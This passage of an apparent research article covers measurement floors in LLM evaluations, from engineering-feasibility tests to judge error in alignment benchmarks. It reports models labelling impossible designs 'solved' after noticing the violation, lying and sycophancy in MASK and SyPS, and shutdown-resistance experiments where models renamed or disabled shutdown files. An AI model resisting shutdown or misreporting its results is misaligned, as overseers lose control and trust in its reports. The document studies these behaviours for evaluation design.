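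With one overall status and the new wording, Opus 5 rejected 14 of the 20 impossible beams when there were no valid answers to lose, 16 when there was one, and 18 when there were three. Yang and Wang had predicted that the rejection rate would fall by at least 30 percentage points as the number of valid answers rose.

Each prompt with no valid answer contained a single question and an instruction to decline if the question had no answer. Opus 5 still accepted 6 of the 20 beams. It accepted only one when the form had a status for each answer. With a single answer, this form offers the same choices as one status for the whole reply, so the five extra rejections must come from differences in wording or from chance.

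The disk results were already evidence against the same explanation. Rejecting a disk means giving up only one valid answer, so Yang and Wang expected the per-answer form to recover at most 35% of the disks Opus 5 missed. It recovered four out of five, and so did the new wording on its own.

### The limit supplied, and feasibility asked alone

The last experiment used another 40 beams and 40 disks, half of them impossible, with all the assumptions stated. Half the impossible designs were only 0.03% or 0.1% beyond the limit. Some prompts included a reference sheet that listed the correct limit and whether the stated value was above or below it. The others included a formatting note of similar length, so that extra text alone could not explain a difference.

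Another version replaced the engineering questions with a question about feasibility only. For a beam, the yes-or-no question was whether the loads could reach the stated factor without collapse. The table gives the number of designs rejected out of 20.

| Prompt | Opus 5, impossible beams | Opus 5, impossible disks | Gemini 3.8 Flash, impossible beams | GPT-6-Luna, impossible disks | GPT-6-Luna, valid disks |
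|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One status, new wording | 8 | 11 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Status per answer | 12 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| One status, limit supplied | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Status per answer, limit supplied | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Feasibility only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 0 |

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had no false alarms with any of these prompts. When asked only about feasibility, they rejected every impossible design, including those they had accepted when they had to give full answers. The difference was largest close to the limit. Of the ten beams that were 0.03% or 0.1% past the collapse limit, Opus 5 rejected none when it had to give one overall status and all ten when asked about feasibility. It still judged the valid beams at the same distance below the limit to be feasible.

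GPT-6-Luna's false alarms disappeared, and it rejected 14 of the 20 impossible disks. It could tell many of the possible disks from the impossible ones, but its general tendency to decline under the full-answer prompts had hidden this. Its reasons for declining valid disks had included the difficulty of the problem and a wrong burst speed, even when the reference sheet gave the right one.

These results show that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash can judge feasibility in at least some cases, but not that either model noticed the flaw while giving a full answer. The yes-or-no question directly raises the possibility of collapse, while a request for four values does not. The reference sheet has a similar weakness, since a model could react to the word "above" without using any mechanics. But the responses with the sheet do show that once Opus 5 was told of the violation, it almost always declined,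 even with a single status for the whole reply.

### Why the format gains did not carry over

Opus 5 made four more rejections on the original beams with a status for each answer than with a single status and the new wording. It also made four more on the latest set of beams, but three fewer on the disks. The change made no difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Part of the explanation is that the form could change few results on these beams. At 10% and 30% beyond collapse, Opus 5 already rejected eight out of ten with the one-status form, and at 0.03% and 0.1% it rejected almost none with either form. The clearer text may also have helped by ruling out the stronger section, but Yang and Wang changed the designs and margins at the same time, so its separate effect is unknown.

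The reversal on the disks may be noise. Opus 5 reached different verdicts under the two forms on 7 of the 20 impossible disks. Its verdict had also changed on 7 of 18 original disks when Yang and Wang repeated the ordinary prompt.

The original beams were also where the misses first appeared, so a prompt chosen to fix those misses needs testing on other designs. The larger gain, from 3 rejections to 10 through wording alone, has not been tested on new designs, because none of the experiments on them included the ordinary wording.

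### Missing replies counted as errors

Gemini 4 Argon rejected only 3 of the 20 impossible beams in the main test, nearly as few as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but for a different reason. It accepted two and did not answer the other 15. Ten of those calls reached the 45-minute time limit, and five ended after repeated errors in Antigravity, the Google command-line program that ran the calls. Yang and Wang count a missing reply as a miss because the model did not reject the design.

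Counting unfinished calls as failures to reject is defensible, but it makes the 15% rejection rate mostly a measure of unfinished calls. The model answered for only five of the 20 beams and rejected three of them. If it had finished and rejected the other 15, its rate would be 90%. In software that waits for a status, a missing reply would cause a delay, while a false "solved" would pass a collapsing beam to the next step.

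Excluding the missing replies would also be wrong, because most of them were for impossible designs. Gemini 4 Argon failed to answer 15 impossible beams and 4 valid ones, and Haiku 5.5 failed to answer 10 impossible beams and 2 valid ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on 5 impossible beams and 1 impossible disk, but on no valid design. Across the study, failed sign-ins, an ordinary technical fault, were split almost evenly, affecting 57 attempts on impossible designs and 62 on valid ones. In contrast, 66 of the 67 Antigravity status errors occurred on impossible designs.

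Something about the impossible problems must therefore have made these calls less likely to finish. The models may have kept searching for a solution that did not exist. Most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's missing replies had reached the output limit, which is consistent with this explanation. But some of its calls tried to use tools that Antigravity cannot switch off and then ended without the structured answer, so the harness probably contributed.

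On the latest set of beams, Gemini 3.8 Flash left 6 or 7 of the 20 impossible designs unanswered, depending on the form. When Yang and Wang graded any usable text from these calls, its rejections rose only from eight to nine with either form. Missing replies therefore explain little of its low score on this set, but nearly all of Gemini 4 Argon's.

### Fitted lapse rates

Yang and Wang also fitted a psychometric function to the rejections, with the false-alarm rate γ in place of the guess rate. For an impossible design with margin *m*, the probability of rejection is

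*P* = γ + (1 − γ − λ)Φ((log₁₀ *m* − log₁₀ μ)/*s*)

Here μ is the margin at the midpoint of the rise, *s* is its width, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error floor of this test is the lapse rate λ, the share of misses that remains no matter how large the violation is.

| Model and designs | Estimated lapse rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, beams, all sets | 0.17 | 0.10–0.25 |
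| Fable 5.1, beams, densest set only | 0.04 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Opus 5, disks | 0.41 | 0.00–0.65 |
| Opus 5, beams | 0.75 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, beams | 0.83 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, beams | 0.63 | 0.24–0.88 |

For Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on beams, the interval for the lapse rate covers every possible value. The test had only four impossible beams at each margin, and the models rejected too few of them to locate the rise in the rejection rate. The results could come from a high lapse rate, or from a lapse rate of zero with a threshold somewhere beyond 30%. Opus 4.8 rejected no beams, so its lapse rate cannot be estimated. Testing larger violations would help more than adding beams at the same margins, because it would show whether the models ever stop missing them.

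Gemini 4 Argon's interval is narrower, but its estimate mainly reflects missing replies. Only Fable 5.1 had enough beams on both sides of its threshold to give a useful estimate, and even that fell from 0.17 to 0.04 when the fit used a single set of designs. The raw counts are more reliable evidence than any of these lapse rates.

### The form or the model

The evidence that the apparent error floor is an artifact of the prompt setup is strongest for the original beams. The form had no correct option for reporting three good answers and one impossible design, and the rule for declining was vague. A clearer rule more than tripled Opus 5's rejections. A person reading the replies would also have found many of the warnings that a scorer checking only the status missed.

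The replies are wrong despite these warnings, because Opus 5 gave a number for a quantity that has no value and labelled it "solved". It still did this, though less often, when each answer had its own status, when the prompt stated every assumption, and when the impossible value was the only thing requested. Other models rejected nearly all the same designs when given the original form. The failure therefore appears to be real, but the first prompt made it much more frequent.

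When Opus 5 fails, it has often found the violation but not reported it. The cause is less clear for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the replies where it accepted beams from the latest set, it never printed a limit, so it may not have checked. The six beams for which it reported a collapse factor below the load suggest that calculating the limit would not always have led it to report the violation.

Research on questions with missing information has found a similar gap. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that, while reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B identified the missing premise in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, yet it made up an answer 42.7% of the time. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), reinforcement learning improved both the detection of missing information and the rate at which models declined to answer, but a clear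 gap remained between the two. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tested the two abilities separately on mathematics problems, using a prompt that told models to reply "I don't know" when a problem had no answer. A form with a single status for several answers can't fully explain such failures.

Yang and Wang suggest that engineering software could prompt the model with the feasibility question before accepting a full answer. This would have taken one short extra call and caught every impossible design that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in the last experiment. It would have caught only 10 of the 14 that GPT-6-Luna accepted across the two forms without the limit, and nobody has tried it on designs with more than one way to fail.

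## Minimum rates of misbehaviour in alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations measure how often a model lies, flatters or manipulates. Evaluators cannot calculate whether a reply is manipulative, so they usually use a second language model as judge. If the judge sometimes flags harmless replies, even a model that never misbehaves will have a measured misbehaviour rate above zero.

### How a judge creates a floor

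Let *p* be the true share of bad replies, *s* the share of bad replies that the judge catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of good replies that it flags. The measured rate *m* is then

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 1%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 3%, the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99, or 3.87%. About three quarters of the flagged replies are false alarms. A perfectly behaved model would still have a measured rate of 3%, so *f* is the floor. If the judge catches every bad reply, the formula becomes the mixture formula for broken test items, with *f* in place of *a*.

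False alarms raise the measured rate of misbehaviour, while misbehaving replies that the judge misses lower it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point at which the two kinds of mistake cancel. For misbehaviour, this is a true rate of *p* = *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*), which is 23% in this example. The judge makes a model look worse than it is if the true rate is below that point, and better if it is above.

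Real judges can have much higher false-alarm rates. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares a deception judge with human labels. The judge flagged 88.9% of the deceptive replies and 11.4% of the honest ones. Of the replies it flagged, 94.4% were deceptive, but that share was so high because about two thirds of all the replies in the comparison were deceptive. For a model that deceives 1% of the time, the same judge would give a measured rate of 12.2%, and only about 7% of the flagged replies would be deceptive.

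### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

In the first example, (3.87% − 3%)/(90% − 3%) gives the true rate of 1%. The evaluator has to estimate *s* and *f* from replies that people have also labelled, and at low rates the result depends as heavily on *f* as the correction for broken items does on *a*. Using 4% for *f* instead of 3% makes the corrected rate negative. Measuring *f* to within one percentage point would require human labels for more than 1,000 harmless replies. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty.

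The correction also fails when *s* is close to *f*, because the denominator is close to zero and magnifies every error. If they are equal, the judge flags good and bad replies equally often, so no formula can recover the true rate.

A judge that misses most bad replies can find none even when some exist. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in software agents that carry out transactions. Even if a judge like this never raised a false alarm, finding no bad replies in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

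Comparing two models adds another problem, since a judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: the difference between *s* and *f* was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The judge was marking exam answers, but a judge of honesty would have the same trouble if it mistook one model's style for evasiveness. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when the judge is poor.

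Evaluators can also have several judges mark the same replies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that the main comparisons held when the judge changed, but the measured rates shifted. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes gave verdicts in a garbled format, which the software counted as "no lie".

### The ARENA project

In July 2026, participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, spent five days testing whether rewording a prompt changes how well a model appears to behave. They used prompts from two published evaluations, MASK and APE, and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

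*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief. The test puts the model under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement, then asks it about the same fact neutrally several times. The model has lied if its neutral answers are consistent and its pressured answer contradicts them. Honest mistakes and evasive answers don't count as lies. In the original results, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The automatic verdicts agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples, but that figure combines missed lies with false alarms, so it can't be used for the correction.

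APE, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, tells a model to argue for a statement, which may be harmless or as extreme as a call to join a terrorist group. A judge decides whether the model tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, found that their judge agreed with a majority of three human annotators on 84% of messages, but only 77% on the most harmful topics. They also had five models judge the same conversations, in which GPT-4o was told to argue for the most harmful statements. Depending on the judge, GPT-4o's measured rate of attempts ranged from 56% to 65% in one set of conversations and from 57% to 74% in another.

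The ARENA participants took two base prompts each from MASK and APE and wrote three for sycophancy. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the prompts in 26 ways, including typos, formatting changes, shifts in tone and hypothetical framing. They ran each of 14 models 20 times on each base prompt and four times on each variation. GPT-4o judged the MASK and APE replies as good or bad, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply in the sycophancy test between 0 and 1.

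The results didn't show that larger models were less affected by rewording, or that changes of tone or framing mattered more than typos. The participants had expected both. The same variation often raised one model's score and lowered another's, and a model's response to a variation in one evaluation didn't carry over to the others. Wording still seemed to have some effect, since almost every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording in the sycophancy test. The difference was less clear in MASK and APE.

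Many scores on the base prompts were close to 0 or 1, which makes the effects of rewording harder to see. A model that never lies on the original prompt can't lie less on a new version. With so few prompts, scores are likely to bunch near these extremes. Suppose a model always lies in half of all MASK scenarios and never in the other half. In a test with two randomly chosen scenarios, it would score 0% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, and repeating the same two scenarios would not bring its score closer to its true rate of 50%. Scores can also bunch in larger tests. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models with 8,830 scored replies, 94% of the truthfulness scores were at the bottom of the penalty scale.

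Four repeats are also too few to reliably detect a low rate of misbehaviour. Each variation in MASK and APE produced eight replies per model, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of its replies has about a 43% chance of showing no misbehaviour in eight.

Hypothetical framing increased sycophancy, and no other effect was consistent. The increase was larger in weaker models, though a few weak Llama models account for most of that trend. The participants knew they were picking one result out of many. Testing 26 variations on three evaluations gives 78 possible comparisons, and about four of them would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

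Hypothetical framing may also change which reply is appropriate. If a user writes "suppose my plan is sound", a model that accepts the premise is doing what the user asked, but a judge may still label the reply sycophantic. Human labels for replies with and without the framing would show whether it had changed the model's behaviour or the judge's accuracy.

The seven base prompts support the claim that wording can change a model's behaviour on some prompts, but they can't show how far a full MASK or APE score depends on wording, or which kinds of rewording matter most. The participants recommend varying the prompts in all such evaluations, which would be worthwhile even if the average effect turned out to be small.

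### Sycophancy on thousands of items

Patterns are clearer with more items. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open-weight models with eight wordings on three datasets, two of which have more than 3,000 items each. One dataset contains statements that rest on unsupported assumptions, and another contains posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute.

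Requests for reassurance generally made the models more sycophantic, and instructions to judge independently made them less so. On part of the data, the researchers also tried two paraphrases of three of the cues. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of sycophantic replies compared with a neutral prompt.

| Dataset and cue | Original wording | Average of two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
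| Statements, request for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 |
| Statements, emotional distress | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Statements, "judge independently" | −19.6 | −18.2 |
| Disputes, request for reassurance | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Disputes, emotional distress | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Disputes, "judge independently" | −4.2 | −2.9 |

The large effects hardly depend on the exact wording. The smallest effect changed sign, so it may be just noise. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests sycophancy in models that process images, reports a similar limit. Differences between kinds of social pressure were about twice as large as differences between paraphrases of the same kind, which was enough to identify the two strongest kinds but not to rank all the weaker ones.

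Another limitation is that the forum dataset includes only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so every reply that sides with the writer counts as sycophantic. A model that condemned everyone would get a perfect score. The instruction to judge independently may have improved the models' judgment or just made them harsher.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Separating these possibilities requires both cases where "yes" is right and cases where "no" is right. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for decisions about whether to act, using two measures from signal-detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a model tells the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs before it says yes.

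If *H* is the share of "yes" answers where yes is right, and *FA* the share where no is right, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*))

Here *d*′ is the sensitivity and *c* is the criterion, which is positive for a cautious model. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model with *H* = 84% and *FA* = 16% has a *d*′ of 2 and a *c* of 0. One with *H* = 50% and *FA* = 2.3% has the same *d*′ but a *c* of 1. The second model distinguishes the cases equally well but answers yes much less often.

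Models with nearly equal accuracy can make opposite errors. On When2Call, a test of when to use a software tool, Gemma-2-9B had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

To compare criteria on a common scale, Dong and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT, with 1,880 questions about physical situations. A typical question is whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room, and its counterpart asks the same about a dangerously wet room. A rule calculates how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal. This evidence score, Δ*U*, runs from −3 to 3, and "yes" is right when it is above zero. They then fit a curve to each model's answers:

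*P*(yes) = σ(*a*(Δ*U* − τ))

Here σ is the same logistic function as in METR's time-horizon curve. The slope *a* measures sensitivity, and the crossing point τ, where half of the model's answers are yes, measures the criterion.

Among the 44 open models tested, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 for the 32-billion one. The criterion depended less on size. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first was reluctant to say yes and the second was too ready to. Of the 21 models whose criterion could be measured well with reasoning switched off, 18 were reluctant to say yes.

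Some of this reluctance came from a preference for the word "no". Rewording the question as "Is using the tool a mistake?" made "no" mean going ahead, so the preference then favoured using the tool. Of the 16 models tested, four had seemed cautious mainly because they preferred "no", while the other 12 remained cautious after the rewording. In honesty or sycophancy tests that ask for "yes" or "no", researchers could mistake the same preference for a character trait.

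The criterion can also move without a change in sensitivity. Dong and colleagues added a direction to the models' internal activity that made them more likely to act, and then trained four models to imitate their altered versions. The crossing point for Qwen3-8B fell from +2.33 to −2.11, with no significant change in sensitivity. Its accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%, because it made more mistakes of the opposite kind. Training on the correct answers instead raised the four models' accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

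The curve is only a rough fit, because the models' answers depended mostly on whether a tool would make things worse and little on how much it would help. For nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half, so their crossing points are extrapolations. A model's criterion on FLIPACT was unrelated to its criterion on When2Call. How readily a model answers yes therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model, and FLIPACT results can't be used to correct a sycophancy score.

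The two measures can also describe judges, with *s* as *H* and *f* as *FA*. The judge with *s* = 90% and *f* = 3% has a *d*′ of 3.16 and a *c* of 0.30. If a change in its instructions moved *c* to zero and left *d*′ unchanged, the judge would catch 94% of bad replies and flag 5.7% of good ones. The floor would nearly double, although the judge would be no worse at telling good replies from bad. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, gives some evidence that instructions can have this effect. Adding worked examples to the judges' prompts shifted their thresholds but didn't consistently improve their agreement with people.

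### Scenarios with no acceptable reply

A misbehaviour rate can also stay high because every reply the test allows is bad or arbitrary. For the unsupported statements in SyPS, the model had to answer "AGREE" or "DISAGREE". In one, the user is convinced that someone who has ignored them for days is taking them for granted. A sensible reply would be that there could be other reasons, but neither word expresses that. Llama-3.2-3B agreed with 50.3% of the statements under the neutral prompt, close to the rate expected by chance. MASK avoids this problem because it doesn't count declining to answer as lying.

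Conflicting instructions are harder to spot. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user told the model to keep requesting maths problems until it received "Done", and then to submit all its answers. At the third request, the model received a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. Continuing as instructed would therefore destroy the work the user had asked for.

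Gemini requested the next problem immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The team counted everything else as non-compliance, including attempts to save the results or submit them early, although this version included no instruction to accept a shutdown. When the user warned of a possible shutdown and told the model to comply, compliance rose to 84%. Some of the remaining failures were more serious, such as attempts to rename the shutdown file or stop it from running. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

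### Rewording until the misbehaviour disappears

The team then told Gemini that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others, and it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied when the team added that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs with the same instructions. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the earlier behaviour better than a drive for self-preservation, but doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

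A commenter objected that the new prompt had only hidden the problem. The model may still recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task, but give more weight to an explicit order. Developers can't write an order for every situation where this reasoning might lead to harm. One of the researchers replied that following instructions was enough to explain the results, so the experiment was no longer evidence of a general drive, although such a drive might exist.

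Both points are reasonable, because the new prompt resolved a real ambiguity but also told the model exactly which behaviour the test measured. In the team's other control, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, which removed the conflict. All three models complied every time, but by then they had nothing to gain from resisting.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Wording had a strong effect here too, but some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials even when the prompt explicitly told them not to. An evaluator who stopped at the first prompt that produced perfect compliance would have missed this.

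Rewording a prompt can also stop it from testing the behaviour it was meant to measure. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to the MASK prompts to be honest and truthful, which raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. The lies this removed were still real under the original prompts, and a user who wants a misleading press statement is unlikely to add that instruction.

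## How to test whether a floor comes from the setup

Checks on saved replies come before any new runs because they take little effort and cannot change what the model does. The search for a better prompt comes last because it is the easiest check to misread. Repeatedly rewording a prompt can remove many errors, whether they came from the setup or from the model.

### Measuring the floor

Measuring a low error rate requires a large sample. A model with a true error rate of *p* gets all *n* independent items right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So if a model makes no errors on *n* items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 items, 1% for 300 and 0.3% for 1,000.

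With a few errors, the textbook interval works badly. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, so three errors in 300 items give a range from −0.1% to 2.1%, and no errors at all give a range of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. If *r* is the measured error rate and *z* is 1.96, its limits are

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The 95% Wilson interval for three errors in 300 items is 0.3% to 2.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the textbook interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and found that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, also does poorly on small tests. For example, Kelly and colleagues had models that solved at least one prompt in each of their 136 families. Every resample gave 100%, so they used the Wilson interval, whose lower limit was 97.3%.

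Repeated attempts don't count as new items. If a model answers each of 500 items six times and the same items fail every time, the 3,000 replies measure the error rate hardly more precisely than 500 would.

The items also have to be easy for the model, and what people find easy is a poor guide to that. Across 19 kinds of task, Kelly and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.64) between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for the models. Using several levels of difficulty, such as sums with two, four and eight digits, is safer because it shows whether the error rate stays level as the items get easier. If the rate is still falling at the easiest level, the test has not reached a floor.

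If item difficulty can be measured, the evaluator can fit the psychometric function twice, once with the lapse rate λ fixed at zero and once with λ free. If the two fits agree, there are too few failures on easy items to distort the rest of the curve. If they disagree, the interval for λ shows whether there are enough data to estimate it. An interval from 0 to 1, like the one for Opus 5 on the beam problems, means the test needs more items far from the threshold.

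### Re-scoring the saved replies

The harness should save every complete prompt and reply, along with the reason each reply ended, so that the evaluator can count refusals, cut-off replies and harness errors separately from wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also recalculated their scores as if all of these non-answers had been correct, which shows the most that non-answers could have lowered the scores. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share of families it got entirely right in all 16 attempts rose from 63.0% to 67.4%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it stayed at 92.4%, so non-answers explain none of that model's errors.

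The next check is to run a second scorer on the same replies, as Karmakar and Chatterjee did on ARC-Challenge.

The evaluator can also test the scorer on replies whose correctness is already known. The correct replies should give the official answers in the forms a model might use, such as a bare letter, a full sentence, or a conclusion after a page that discusses every option. The scorer should accept all of these and reject a matching set of wrong answers, including replies that mention the right option and then dismiss it. If it accepts all 300 replies in a varied correct set, it probably rejects fewer than 1% of similar correct replies. Some test replies should come from real models, since an evaluator won't think of every form.

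A language model can serve as the second scorer, but its verdicts depend on its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure this sensitivity before they replace a rigid scorer with a judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of replies to ten questions, 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. A judge's usual preference changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues wrote 100 versions of a judging prompt for GPT-4o-mini, and its ranking of four models changed in 36% of them.

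Those judges had to decide which reply was better. Comparing a reply with an official answer is easier, and judges do it more consistently. When Hua and colleagues repeated their ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as judge, no model's average accuracy differed by more than 0.8 percentage points from the result with Gemini 2.0 Flash. That is close enough for ranking models, but a difference of 0.8 points is nearly as large as a 1% floor. The largest difference was for Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, whose accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.020 when it judged its own replies.

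Unfinished answers, like the decimals cut short in DROP, need new runs, and so does any test of a different answer format.

### Auditing passes as well as failures

The evaluator should then read the failed items for wrong answer keys, contradictions and missing requirements. Reading a sample of the passed items is just as important, though most audits don't do it.

A reply can be scored as correct even when its reasoning is wrong. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) read replies to a short puzzle about brothers and sisters. Weak models gave few correct answers, and in some of these, several reasoning mistakes had happened to produce the right number. The researchers changed the scores of those replies by hand.

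For strong models, even a low rate of false passes matters, because there are so many passes. Kelly and colleagues re-checked only failed replies. GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts. If 1% of the replies marked correct were actually wrong, that would add 32 errors and raise its error rate from 2.2% to 3.2%. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, and the short, objective answers make it less likely, but checking only the failures could not have revealed it.

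Failures also need to be compared with passes. In the same study, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. These figures don't show that hedging is a sign of failure, because nobody labelled the correct replies and, as Kelly and colleagues point out, the models may hedge just as often when they are right.

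It helps to mix passed and failed items together and hide the verdicts from the reviewer, because a reviewer who knows that a strong model failed an item will look harder for a fault in it and will tend to find one.

### Repeating each item

Running each item several times distinguishes items the model always gets wrong from those it sometimes gets wrong. Kelly and colleagues calculated their rates for four attempts by counting combinations. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from six. If five of the six are correct, five of the 15 combinations contain only correct answers, so the chance of four successes is 33%, and four failures are impossible.

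Two invented models in the table have the same 3% error rate but fail in opposite ways. The other rows show results for GPT-6.2 Astra at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Fails a single attempt | Fails four attempts | Passes four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: the same 3% of items always fail | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Invented: every item fails 3% of the time | 3% | almost never | 88.5% |
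| GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | 5.1% | 2.1% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort | 2.2% | 2.1% | 97.5% |

More reasoning removed nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's scattered errors but did not change its rate of constant failure. An evaluator who had run the model only once per item, at low effort, would have seen a 5% error rate and could not have known that it combined both kinds of error.

Scattered errors point to random lapses or to faults in the harness, and the harness logs should show which. Constant errors are harder to interpret, because a wrong key, a confusing template and a missing skill all produce them. Testing close variants of the item helps separate these causes. Among the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' study, 61% to 85% of the four-prompt families with any failure had failures on only one prompt. The models therefore had most of the skill that the failed prompt needed.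 But different models tended to fail the same prompt. In families that at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if failures were spread at random. The wording or image in that prompt must be hard or faulty, and the only way to tell which is to inspect it.

Repeating the same prompt is useless if the model always chooses the most likely next token, as in the set-membership test. The evaluator has to allow some randomness or use several wordings of it.

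### Changing one setup factor at a time

If errors remain after these checks, the evaluator can change the setup one factor at a time to see which one matters. The items, the model version and the scorer should stay the same. The output limit is a good first factor to change, followed by the answer format, the wording and order of the instructions, any worked examples, and any earlier turns.

Because both runs use the same items, the evaluator can compare them item by item. Suppose a new prompt gives these invented results on 1,000 items:

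| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 950 | 6 |
| Old prompt wrong | 24 | 20 |

The number of errors falls from 44 to 26. McNemar's test ignores the 970 items with the same result under both prompts and looks only at the 30 that changed. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 is 0.0014. With larger numbers, a quicker version is

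χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of items that changed in each direction. Here it is 18²/30, or 10.8, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. An evaluator who treated the two runs as separate samples, and compared 44 errors with 26, would get a much weaker *P* value of about 0.03.

At least six items have to change before the test can give a significant result, because five changes all in the same direction give a *P* value of 0.0625. If a model makes only five errors in 1,000 items, a prompt that fixes all five and breaks nothing still won't produce a significant result. Testing more items would help, but more attempts at the same items would not. A small experiment can still give a significant result if the effect is large. Seven changes in one direction and none in the other give a *P* value of 0.016, which is the value for the new wording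 in the beam experiments.

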